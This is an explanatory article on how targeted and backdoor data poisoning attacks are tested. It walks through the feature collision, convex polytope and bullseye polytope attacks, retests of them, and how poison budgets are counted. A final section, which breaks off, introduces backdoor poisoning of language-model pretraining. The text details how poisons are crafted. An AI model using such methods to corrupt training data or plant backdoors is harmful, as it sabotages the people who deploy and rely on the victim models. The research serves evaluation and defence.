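# How targeted data poisoning attacks are evaluated, and why test design changes the apparent strength of attacks and defences

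## What a targeted poisoning attack is and how its success is counted

In a targeted data poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong answer on one chosen input, while its other answers stay the same. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Published rates for a single attack can range from near zero to near 100 per cent, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

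### One attempt, from start to finish

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. Suppose an attacker wants an airport scanner to label one particular bag as safe, and she can change only a few of the training images. She takes pictures of bags that really are safe and changes their pixels by amounts too small to notice. A person who checks every training image sees ordinary safe bags in these pictures and labels them correctly. The trained model's accuracy on held-out images looks normal, so the airport starts using the scanner. It performs well on other bags but labels the attacker's bag as safe.

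The bag is the *target*, and "safe" is the *poison class*, the wrong label that the attacker wants the target to receive. The clean pictures she started from are *base images*, the altered versions are *poisons*, and the model that the airport trains on them is the *victim model*. Her attack differs from an evasion attack, in which someone alters the input to an already trained model, because she never alters the scan of the bag.

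An attacker could plausibly get images into someone else's training set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker could leave images online and wait for a data-collecting bot to pick them up. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work finding that a buyer of expired web domains could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, or about 40,000 images.

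Geiping and colleagues test their attack by choosing a target image, a poison class and some base images at random. They compute the pixel changes, put the altered images back into the training set, train a new network to completion and check which label it gives the target. One such run, from the choice of target to the predicted label, is a *trial*. A trial succeeds if the network gives the target the label the attacker intended, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that succeed.

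The initial weights, the order of the images, and the crops and flips that most people apply to them are random, so the same poisons can work on one victim and fail on the next. Geiping and colleagues therefore usually take ten random targets and, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, train eight victims on each poisoned dataset. They average the results over the eight victims for each target, then over the ten targets. This yields 80 trained models but only ten targets, so training more victims would not correct for a set of targets that happened to be easy.

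### The attacker's problem in symbols

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p);\, w_*\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell(D_{tr};\, w)$$

Here $x_t$ is the target; $y_p$ is the poison class; $D_p$ is the set of poisons; $D_{tr}$ is the whole training set, including the poisons; and $w$ is the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model with given parameters fits given data, so it is low when the model assigns an image the label attached to it.

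The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which looks for the parameters $w_*$ with the lowest loss on $D_{tr}$. The left-hand part is the attacker's search, among the poisons she may make, for those that lead this training to parameters that fit the pair "this bag, safe". That pair is not in the training data. If she could add it, the network would simply learn it and she would hardly need an attack. The formula has no term for keeping other predictions unchanged. The attacker relies on the small number of poisons and their correct labels to limit such changes, and a tester has to check for them separately.

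The difficulty is that $D_p$ affects the left-hand side only through $w_*$. To find out how one pixel of one poison changes the loss on the target, the attacker would have to trace its effect through the entire training run, thousands of updates that each depend on the one before. Geiping and colleagues call this intractable for deep networks. Exact answers do exist for very small models. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encoded the data changes, the training and the test in a single problem and handed it to a solver. With a one-layer linear model, 100 training points and an hour of computing, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. (Their attacker wanted to raise the overall error, but the formulation extends to single targets.)

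"Intractable" may now be slightly too strong. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes gradients through a full training run and uses them to craft poisons, again to lower overall accuracy. But each improvement to the poisons requires training another model, and following a gradient is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

Attackers therefore solve an easier problem that they hope approximates the real one. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, follows only a couple of steps of the victim's training, yet Geiping and colleagues estimate that it needs nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. Feature collision makes a poison resemble the target in the network's internal representation. Gradient matching makes the poisons move the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. These shortcuts are still in use. *SAGE* takes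 feature collision, gradient matching and a third method, bullseye polytope, as its representative clean-label attacks.

A trial may fail because the victim was hard to poison or because the shortcut suited that victim badly, and the ASR does not distinguish between the two. A low ASR is therefore evidence only about the attack tested, and a better attack might succeed more often.

### What a test has to fix

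The experimenter must first choose the targets and poison classes. In an illustrative experiment that trained the whole network, Shafahi and colleagues used "airplane" as the target class and "frog" as the poison class. Geiping and colleagues object that using fixed pairs can give a misleading overall success rate, because some pairs and some individual images are easier to poison than others. They therefore draw the class pairs and the images at random.

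Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term *clean-label* for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. An honest labeller looks at the poison and gives it the label of its base image, which is normally the poison class. Not all targeted attacks are clean-label. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who also wants one test point to receive a chosen label, but who can only flip labels and cannot change the data points. Some poisons described as clean-label also fail to meet the definition. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a published attack and shows one of its cat images, which is so distorted that it is no longer recognisable as a cat.

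To rule such images out, most tests now set a *perturbation radius*, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Common values are 8 and 16. A larger ε gives the attacker more freedom to alter the image but makes the changes easier for a human checker to notice. The original feature collision attack had no hard limit, only a penalty for differing from the base image.

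The *poison budget*, *b*, is how much of the training data the attacker may alter or add. Researchers usually state it as a percentage, which doesn't show how many images are involved. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, while the best-known experiment by Shafahi and colleagues used a single poison alongside about 1,800 clean pictures of dogs and fish. Xu and colleagues write ε for the budget, so "ε = 1%" in their paper and "ε = 8" in another refer to different things.

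A budget of 500 poisons can also be either swapped into the training set or added to it. A *replacing* attack substitutes each poison for its own base image, so the training set keeps its size, while an *adding* attack keeps all the clean data and adds the poisons to it. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, replacing leaves 49,500 clean images and a poison share of 1 per cent, while adding leaves all 50,000 and a share of 0.99 per cent. The shares are almost equal, but Xu and colleagues describe replacing as notably easier for the attacker because it also removes clean data. They concede that a real attacker would usually have no control over the clean set, but they follow the field's usual practice and replace anyway. The dog-and-fish experiment added its poisons to the clean data.

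How the victim trains probably matters more than any of this. In *transfer learning*, the victim starts from a network already trained on other data and either trains only a new final layer or fine-tunes the whole network. In *training from scratch*, every parameter starts from a random value. Feature collision depends on the poison staying close to the target in the network's internal representation. It stays close if the earlier layers are frozen, but Shafahi and colleagues observed that when those layers are trained too, they change until the poison is back among the images of its own class and no longer near the target.

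Attackers are conventionally classed by how much they know about the victim model. A *white-box* attacker knows it in full, a *grey-box* attacker knows part of it, such as the architecture, and a *black-box* attacker knows nothing about it. Researchers do not apply these labels consistently. Sosnin and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the initial parameters, the order of the training data and the parameter values at every step. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture and the training scheme, but the victim models trained from scratch start from eight random initialisations. Geiping and colleagues also test against random initialisations, with an attacker who knows the architecture but not the training procedure, and they call that setting grey-box. Comparing "white-box" results across papers therefore requires checking what each attacker knew.

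The number of trials depends mostly on money, because each trial requires training a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues settled on 100 per experiment as a compromise, while some of the papers they retested had used 50, 30 or ten. Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 in their main from-scratch experiment.

### What counts as a success

A trial succeeds only when the victim model gives the target the poison class. If the attacker wants the model to label an otter as a Labrador and it labels it as a beaver, the trial fails. Geiping and colleagues say explicitly that they do not count other misclassifications as successes, and they add that the target usually loses its correct label before it gets the wanted one. A paper that counted every error would therefore report a higher success rate for the same poisons. With only two classes the distinction disappears, because the only wrong label is the one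 the attacker wants. The dog-and-fish experiment had two classes, and perhaps the airport scanner does too.

Some trials would succeed without any poison, because clean models sometimes make the mistake the attacker wants. The rate at which this happens is the *no-attack baseline*, and only success above that rate should be attributed to the attack. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and poison class from one analysis for this reason. A random sample should contain fewer such pairs, because they chose half of their targets from those that clean models most often get wrong.

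### Attacks on accuracy, and backdoors

Much of this vocabulary also applies to two other kinds of poisoning. An *untargeted* (or indiscriminate) attack tries to make the model worse in general, so the damage shows in its overall accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, and the accuracy of a simple classifier, logistic regression, fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The targeted attack in the dog-and-fish experiment lowered the victim model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average, too little for anyone to detect the attack by watching overall accuracy.

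A *backdoor* attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of some training images, so that the model later misclassifies any image that carries the patch. The attacker must therefore also add the trigger to the input at test time, but she does not need to know in advance which image she will want misclassified.

Many authors distinguish backdoors from targeted attacks, but not all do. Schwarzschild and colleagues put both under "targeted misclassification" and call the kind without a trigger "triggerless". Khan and Abusaqer use "targeted" for backdoors, which is reasonable because the attacker chooses the label. They report attack success rates between 96.67 and 100 per cent, but these are not comparable with the rates for targeted poisoning, because their attacker stamped a visible white square on at least 5 per cent of the training images and changed the labels too. They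 also count success differently, as the share of test images from other classes that a single trained model assigns to the attacker's class once the square is added. With 2,000 test images in ten classes, one model gives roughly 1,800 yes-or-no results, whereas in a trial of targeted poisoning it gives only one.

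## Feature collision and convex polytope: retesting the attacks of 2018 and 2019

Shafahi and colleagues presented the *feature collision* attack in 2018 and measured its success on CIFAR-10 in sets of 30 trials, or 50 in one case. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, used 50 targets to test its successor, *convex polytope*. Two years later Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt both tests and ran 100 random trials of each, measuring success rates of 92 per cent for feature collision and 88 per cent for convex polytope. When they then changed the tests piece by piece, the rates for the same two attacks ranged from 4 to 100 per cent. The way each attack makes its poisons explains much of this range.

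### Feature collision: a poison that imitates the target

An image classifier usually has two parts. Most of its layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the image's *features*, and a final linear layer picks a label from those numbers. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$. The attacker takes a target $x_t$ and a base image $x_b$ from the poison class. She looks for a poison $x_p$ that has the target's features but still looks like the base image:

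$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the poison's features match the target's, the right-hand term is small when the poison's pixels match those of the base image, and the number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps. She changes the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to the target's. Then she takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which moves the pixels back towards their original values.

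A clean model would put the finished poison in the target's class, but the poison carries the poison-class label. A victim that trains on it has to shift its decision boundary to classify it as labelled. Because the target has nearly the same features and is not in the training set to counter this shift, it tends to cross the boundary too. Shafahi and colleagues found that one poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average when the victim trained only its final layer.

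A single poison fails when the victim trains every layer, so for that case Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. Before the optimisation, they blended the target into each base image at 30 per cent opacity, as a faint *watermark*. The network would then have to learn features that separate the target from 50 different watermarked pictures. A moderately sized network often can't, and the target moves into the poison class along with the poisons. In a demonstration on one airplane image, the attack needed the watermark, the variety of base images and the optimisation, and failed when they left out any one of them.

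### Convex polytope: poisons that surround the target

Feature collision requires knowing $f$. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can train several *substitute models* and make the poison collide with the target in all of them. But each network adds hundreds or thousands of numbers that must match. Zhu and colleagues observed that the target then starts to appear in the poison as the optimiser runs. When they made poisons from pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail became visible in one hook picture and almost a whole fish in another. The poisons still often failed on new networks, because a match in the substitutes' features doesn't guarantee one in the victim's.

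Their alternative asks for less. The poisons no longer have to resemble the target, as long as they surround it. Suppose the attacker has $k$ poisons and $m$ substitute models with features $f_1,\dots,f_m$. She solves

$$\min_{c,\,x_p}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|f_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

where the coefficients $c_{ij}$ are at least zero and add up to one for each network, and no pixel of a poison differs from its base image by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features. All such averages together fill a solid shape with the poisons at its corners, the *convex polytope*, so the loss is zero when the target lies inside that shape in every substitute model. The denominator only stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

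Surrounding the target works because of a theorem that Zhu and colleagues proved. The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label. The region where a linear classifier assigns a given label is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points, so if all the poisons are in the region, the target must be too. Conversely, if the target lies outside the polytope, some flat boundary separates it from the poisons, and a classifier with that boundary would label them differently.

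The guarantee holds only if the target lies inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, the victim gives every poison its label, and the features do not change during training. The attacker cannot check the first condition. To improve her odds on an unknown network, she uses dropout while making the poisons. Dropout turns off random units, so each substitute model behaves like a slightly different network at every step. Against a victim that trains all its layers, she tries to surround the target at several depths of the network at once.

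Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that convex polytope has no reason to continue once the target is barely inside the shape, where a slightly different network may put it outside again. They fix every coefficient at $1/k$, so the loss reaches zero only when the target sits at the centre. They also tried nine uneven sets of fixed coefficients, and the more even sets generally did better, which suggests that the centring itself helps. Since the attacker no longer searches for coefficients, the time to make five poisons fell from about 17 hours to 47 minutes. (Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the case with equal coefficients. Strictly, equal coefficients give bullseye polytope, where only the average of the poisons has to match the target. In feature collision each poison has to match it.)

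### The tests in the original papers

In the dog-and-fish experiment, the victim froze InceptionV3, a standard pre-trained network, and trained a new final layer with the Adam optimiser. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target, and it succeeded every time. An earlier method had reached 57 per cent on the same task. The researchers caution against expecting 100 per cent in general, because the final layer here had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and so could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

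Their harder test used a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an old network design, that labelled 74.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. The network had already trained on the clean training set, and they trained all its layers for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the same images plus the poisons, again with Adam. With 50 poisons and 30 random targets, the attack made the network label birds as dogs about 60 per cent of the time and airplanes as frogs 53 per cent of the time. The rate was 70 per cent for the 50 airplanes that the clean network had labelled correctly but with the least confidence. Thirty trials give a standard error of about 9 points, so even the gap between 53 and 70 could be partly luck.

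Zhu and colleagues always used frogs as targets and "ship" as the poison class. They pre-trained their networks on 48,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and fine-tuned the final layer on 500 of the remaining 2,000. Five of those 500 were poisoned ships, made from the same five base images for each of the 50 frogs. The perturbation radius was 0.1, or 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. They fine-tuned with Adam, using a learning rate chosen to make the victim overfit.

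The attacker in these tests never saw the victim model and worked instead with 18 substitute models, three from each of six architectures. Six of the eight victims had one of those architectures but different random seeds, and the other two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, had architectures she had not used. Convex polytope succeeded on nearly half or more of the frogs against most victims, while feature collision, with the same 18 models, never succeeded on more than half. When the victim trained all its layers, convex polytope almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target with poisons at several layers of the network. This version succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on every victim whose architecture the attacker had used, but GoogLeNet, which differed more from the substitutes, remained very hard to poison.

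In an independent rerun of the final-layer test, Aghakhani and colleagues used only 800 of the usual 4,000 optimisation steps, and convex polytope succeeded slightly less often, in 37.25 per cent of cases on average over the eight victims. To find out why trials fail, they also examined similar runs of their own attack. The victims labelled only about 84 per cent of the poisons as ships, which breaks a condition of the theorem. The usual cause was clean frog images in the fine-tuning set whose features lay so close to the target's that they outweighed the poisons.

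### How closely the retests match the originals

For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly chose one of ten pre-trained networks of the required type, a target, a poison class and base images. They otherwise followed the original papers as closely as they could. They tested feature collision with 50 watermarked poisons on a small AlexNet, training all its layers. For convex polytope, they used five poisons and a radius of 25.5 on a ResNet-18, training only its final layer on 500 images.

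The resulting 92 per cent for feature collision is far above the 53 to 60 per cent that Shafahi and colleagues reported for random targets, so the rebuilt test was easier in some way. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned the victim for 20 epochs instead of ten. The learning rate is unclear because they define it as 0.001 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.000016, but print a value ten times as large. The smaller value is close to the original learning rate. If they used the larger one, the victim took much bigger steps towards fitting the poisons.

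In the rebuilt test of convex polytope, the attacker made her poisons on the same ResNet-18 that she then attacked, so she knew the victim's frozen layers exactly. Zhu and colleagues had designed the attack for someone who doesn't know them. The white-box success rate of 88 per cent therefore does not reproduce their result of roughly one half.

All drops in success rate in the retests are relative to these high baselines. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 100 trials, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

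| Test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original setting | 92 | 88 |
| Augmentation and normalisation, with Adam | 42 | 37 |
| Augmentation and normalisation, with SGD | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 (no change) |
| Perturbation radius of 8 | 7 | 80 |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 |
| Victim of a different architecture | 4 | 16 |
| Mirrored target | 7 | 40 |
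| Class pair from the original paper | 80 | 83 |

The two columns don't show which attack is stronger. Feature collision faced a victim that could change all its features and had 50 poisons to do it with, while convex polytope had five poisons and a victim whose features stayed fixed. (Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset, which bears on how to count a poison budget.)

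### When the victim trains differently

Four of the changes concern the victim's training. The attacker still knows the network, but the network is a type that practitioners are more likely to use.

According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, neither original test used data augmentation, the random crops and flips that are routine in training image classifiers. They added it to the pre-training, along with normalisation, a rescaling of pixel values that the convex polytope baseline already included. Augmentation helps a network recognise images it has not seen. In their lists of trained models, ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 87 to 95 per cent and AlexNet's from 74 to 82. A network that generalises better probably places the target more firmly among images of its own class, which makes it harder for the poisons to change how the target is classified. With Adam as the optimiser, feature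 collision's success rate fell to 42 per cent and convex polytope's to 37.

They then replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD), the usual optimiser for such networks, and concluded that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Convex polytope's success rate did fall, from 37 to 12 per cent, but feature collision's rose from 42 to 51 per cent, although a gap of that size could be chance. Feature collision may have done better under SGD because it depends on a victim network that fits its training images closely. With augmentation, the AlexNet reached 90 per cent accuracy on its training images under Adam and 99 per cent under SGD.

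No retest changed the optimiser alone, and the convex polytope comparison has two further problems. Every ResNet-18 in the list of CIFAR-10 models was trained with SGD, so it is hard to tell which network gave the 37 per cent "with Adam", or whether the 88 per cent baseline also came from SGD. Schwarzschild and colleagues also give two figures for SGD, 19.09 per cent in the main text and 12 per cent in the appendix. One hundred trials can't produce 19.09 per cent (21 successes in 110 would), so that figure presumably comes from another run. I would not trust either figure to the last digit, but both are far below 88 per cent.

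Changing the architecture hurt feature collision even more. Against a ResNet-18 it succeeded in 4 of 100 trials. A clean ResNet-18 of this type mislabels about 13 per cent of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign an image to a randomly chosen poison class about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the attack did little better than no attack. Shafahi and colleagues' account of the watermark suggests why. Watermarking relies on a network too limited to learn features that separate the target from 50 watermarked pictures, and a ResNet-18 is more capable than a cut-down AlexNet. Convex polytope stayed at 88 per cent only because its baseline victim was already a ResNet-18.

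The last change in training is to the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that none of the earlier experiments was real transfer learning, because the victim was fine-tuned on images it had already seen in pre-training. That is true of feature collision on CIFAR-10, but Zhu and colleagues report that for convex polytope they kept the 2,000 images for fine-tuning and attack out of pre-training. Their pre-training and fine-tuning did use the same ten classes, however, so the frozen features were already trained to distinguish frogs from ships.

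In the retest, the victim was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Convex polytope now succeeded in all 100 trials. The pre-trained features were not trained to separate frogs from ships, so they probably leave the two closer together, which makes a frog easier to surround. Feature collision succeeded in 16 per cent of trials, up from 4 per cent against the other ResNet-18. The appendix records the 16 per cent as a loss of 76 points, but that is relative to a baseline in which the victim was an AlexNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that both attacks gain from the more realistic data. A practitioner who downloads a network and adapts it to new classes may be easier to poison than the original experiments implied.

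### When the attacker can do less or knows less

The remaining changes weaken the attacker. A low score here is consistent with a paper that assumed a stronger attacker, but it limits what readers can infer from that paper about real attacks.

With a perturbation radius of 8, the success rate of feature collision fell to 7 per cent. The watermark alone can far exceed that limit, because blending in 30 per cent of another image can shift a pixel by as much as 76 levels out of 255. If the limit applies to the whole difference from the untouched base image, it rules out the watermark, which the attack needs against a victim that trains all its layers. In the dog-and-fish experiment, which used no watermark, Shafahi and colleagues kept their 100 per cent success rate even with a radius of 2.

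Convex polytope's success rate fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the smaller radius significantly diminished every attack, but this drop is about one and a half standard errors and could be noise. When Aghakhani and colleagues varied the radius for bullseye polytope, the attack succeeded in 42.5 per cent of trials at 25.5 levels, 33 per cent at about 8, and 4.5 per cent at about 2.5. Raising the radius above 25.5 made almost no difference. These attacks therefore stop working below some radius, but 8 levels is still above it when the victim's features stay fixed.

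To test an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, Schwarzschild and colleagues made the poisons on one type of network and trained another type on them. Feature collision scored 4 per cent when the poisons were made on an AlexNet and the victim was a ResNet-18. It also scored 4 per cent in the architecture retest, where the attacker apparently made the poisons on a ResNet-18. (These can't have been the same test, because a backdoor attack in the same study scored 2 per cent in one and 18 per cent in the other.) Not knowing the architecture therefore didn't measurably weaken feature collision, because the attack had already failed against a ResNet-18.

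Convex polytope scored 16 per cent when poisons made on a ResNet-18 were used against a MobileNetV2. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrongly say that the original work had not considered this scenario. Zhu and colleagues designed the attack for it and tested two unfamiliar architectures, and the 2021 paper's own overview of earlier experiments credits them with black-box tests. The important difference is that Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute models and the retest used one. The 16 per cent result shows that poisons made on a single network transfer badly, but it is weak evidence about the attack in its original form. Schwarzschild and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that using several substitute models helps both attacks against unknown victims.

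Not knowing the victim's training data can weaken an attack as much as not knowing its architecture. In most of the original tests, the substitute models had trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim. When Aghakhani and colleagues used substitutes that shared no training images with the victim's feature extractor, the success rates of both convex polytope and bullseye polytope fell to between 20 and 25 per cent.

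Mirroring the target simulates a situation in which the attacker has one photograph of her car and the deployed camera takes a different one. Her poisons fit the features of the exact image she used, and a mirrored copy has somewhat different features, especially in a network that never saw mirrored images in training. With mirrored targets, the success rate of feature collision fell to 7 per cent and that of convex polytope to 40 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, since a new photograph would usually differ more than a mirror image does. An attacker can prepare for such differences by making poisons for the average features of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles, as Aghakhani and colleagues did. Using five photographs instead of one, with no extra poisons, raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points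 to almost 50 per cent when the victim trained only its final layer.

### Did the fixed class pairs flatter the attacks?

Both original papers relied on particular pairs of classes, which could have inflated their results. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates depend heavily on the pair and change dramatically when the pairs are random, but the results in their own table give little support to that for these two attacks. Feature collision succeeded 80 per cent of the time with airplanes as targets and "frog" as the poison class, compared with 92 per cent for random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded 83 per cent of the time with frogs as targets and "ship" as the poison class, compared with 88 per cent for random pairs.

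The original pair was harder to attack in both cases, so using it had not made the attacks look stronger. The 12-point gap for feature collision is about two and a half standard errors and is probably real. The 5-point gap for convex polytope is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Aghakhani and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They tested a version of bullseye polytope on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair, and it succeeded in 40.83 per cent of cases on average. The rate for frogs and "ship" had been 47.25 per cent, but that figure comes from only 50 frogs, so this gap may also be noise. Random pairs are still the better design, but the choice of pair explains very little of the difference between the original results and the low scores in the retests.

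### What the original authors could answer

Neither paper claimed that its attack would work on any network. Shafahi and colleagues wanted to show that clean-label poisoning of a single target is possible at all, and they chose a small AlexNet because measuring an attack means retraining the network hundreds of times. They also listed the extra techniques the attack needed to succeed when all layers are trained. Zhu and colleagues called their paper "a call for attention to this security concern". Both papers hold up as demonstrations, because in 2021 the attacks worked at least as often as reported in settings close to the original ones. The retesters were not hostile to the original work, since Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland is an author of both original papers and the 2021 paper that retested them.

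The claim that the attacks are weaker than advertised also depends on which earlier result is used for comparison. With augmentation and SGD, feature collision scored 51 per cent, far below the 92 per cent of the rebuilt baseline but only two points below the 53 per cent that Shafahi and colleagues had published for random airplanes.

Shafahi and colleagues' best argument is that the white-box assumption can be realistic, because many practitioners use a well-known public network as their feature extractor and an attacker can download the same one. The retest closest to that situation used CIFAR-100, and convex polytope never failed in it. However, that retest allowed a radius of 25.5, and the smaller radius was tested separately. Testing one change at a time cannot show how the changes combine. Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a benchmark that imposes several of them together on every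 attack. With 25 poisons among 2,500 images, convex polytope succeeded there in 33 per cent of trials and feature collision in 22 per cent.

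## Poison budget: percentage of the data or number of samples

In one of their retests, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the attacker's budget at 1 per cent of the training data and changed only the size of the dataset. One per cent of 500 images is 5 poisons, while 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is 500. Reporting only "1%" hides this hundredfold difference. The count alone is also not enough, because 500 poisons are 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 but would be half of a training set of 1,000.

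### The same 1 per cent at different sizes

This test kept each attack in its own rebuilt setting. Feature collision was tested on a small AlexNet with all layers trained, and convex polytope on a ResNet-18 with only the final layer trained. A third attack, the *clean-label backdoor*, was tested on a network trained from scratch. The attacker distorts pictures from one class to make them hard for a network to classify, then stamps a small patch on each and leaves the correct label in place. The table gives success rates in per cent.

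| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80 | 43 | 68 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 |

Convex polytope ranks first and the backdoor last with 500 training images, but the order is exactly reversed with 50,000. Two researchers who both report a budget of 1 per cent could therefore publish opposite rankings if their training sets differ in size.

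The individual figures are less precise than they look. Schwarzschild and colleagues report running 100 trials per experiment, but their error margins for these three attacks fit about 50, which makes the standard error as large as 7 points. Convex polytope also scored 100 per cent in the first row but 88 per cent in the baseline test, although both used five poisons and 500 images. If the true rate were 88 per cent, the chance of 50 successes in 50 trials would be about 1 in 600, so the two tests probably differed in some way. These discrepancies are too small to explain a fall from 100 to 26 per cent or a rise from 6 to 92 per cent.

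Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain why the curves cross, but how each attack works suggests some reasons. Convex polytope only works if the victim classifies every poison as labelled. The final layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features per image, so it can fit almost any labelling of 500 images, including the poisons, but not of 50,000. The target's own class also grows from 50 clean images to 5,000, and more of them will lie close to the target, where Aghakhani and colleagues found that clean images can outweigh the poisons. The extra poisons probably help the attacker little, because her optimiser stops as soon as the target is inside the polytope, and 500 poisons may enclose it when each has barely moved.

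In feature collision, by contrast, the attacker makes each poison resemble the target separately. Adding poisons therefore adds wrongly labelled near-copies of the target, and a victim that trains all its layers can fit them. The backdoor works only if the network learns to recognise a patch it has never seen, which seems to take several hundred examples. But part of the backdoor's rise in success may come from longer training. If the victim always trained for the baseline's 100 epochs, it made about 400 updates on 500 images and about 39,000 on the full set.

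### One victim for all the attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues then repeated the test in the uniform setting of their benchmark. They ran every attack against a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, with its layers frozen and a new final layer trained on CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation radius was 8, and the poisoned share of the data stayed at 1 per cent.

Convex polytope rose from 19 per cent with 5 poisons to 33 per cent with 25, then fell to 4 per cent with 500. Feature collision varied between 2 and 23 per cent with no clear trend. The backdoor never exceeded 5 per cent, presumably because a victim with frozen layers cannot learn to detect a new patch. The backdoor's steep rise in the first version therefore depended on the victim used there as well as on the number of poisons. Convex polytope still led in the small datasets and trailed in the large ones.

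A companion experiment in the same setting fixed the dataset at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons instead. Comparing the two experiments separates the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their share of the data, which neither experiment can do alone. The last two columns again show success rates in per cent.

| Poisons | Training images | Share of data | Share of poison class | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
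|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 1% | 10% | 22 | 33 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 10% | 14 | 2 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 100% | 93 | 49 |

With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 14 per cent of the time in the larger dataset and 93 per cent of the time in the smaller one. For this attack and victim, the number of poisons alone is a very weak predictor of success. The percentage of the data poisoned is a somewhat better predictor, but it doesn't explain why convex polytope's success rate fell from 33 to 2 per cent while that percentage stayed at 1 per cent.

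The fourth column may matter most. I assume that all poisons come from one class, as is usual in these attacks, and that the classes are equal in size. Each class in the smaller dataset then has 250 images. An attacker with 250 poisons has therefore altered every image in the poison class, so the victim learns that class only from poisons, which the figure "10% of the data" doesn't show.

### Backdoors in language models: a nearly constant count

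For language models, which have much larger training sets, the evidence favours measuring the poison budget as a number of samples. Earlier work on poisoning their *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the model and its training data grow.

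The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

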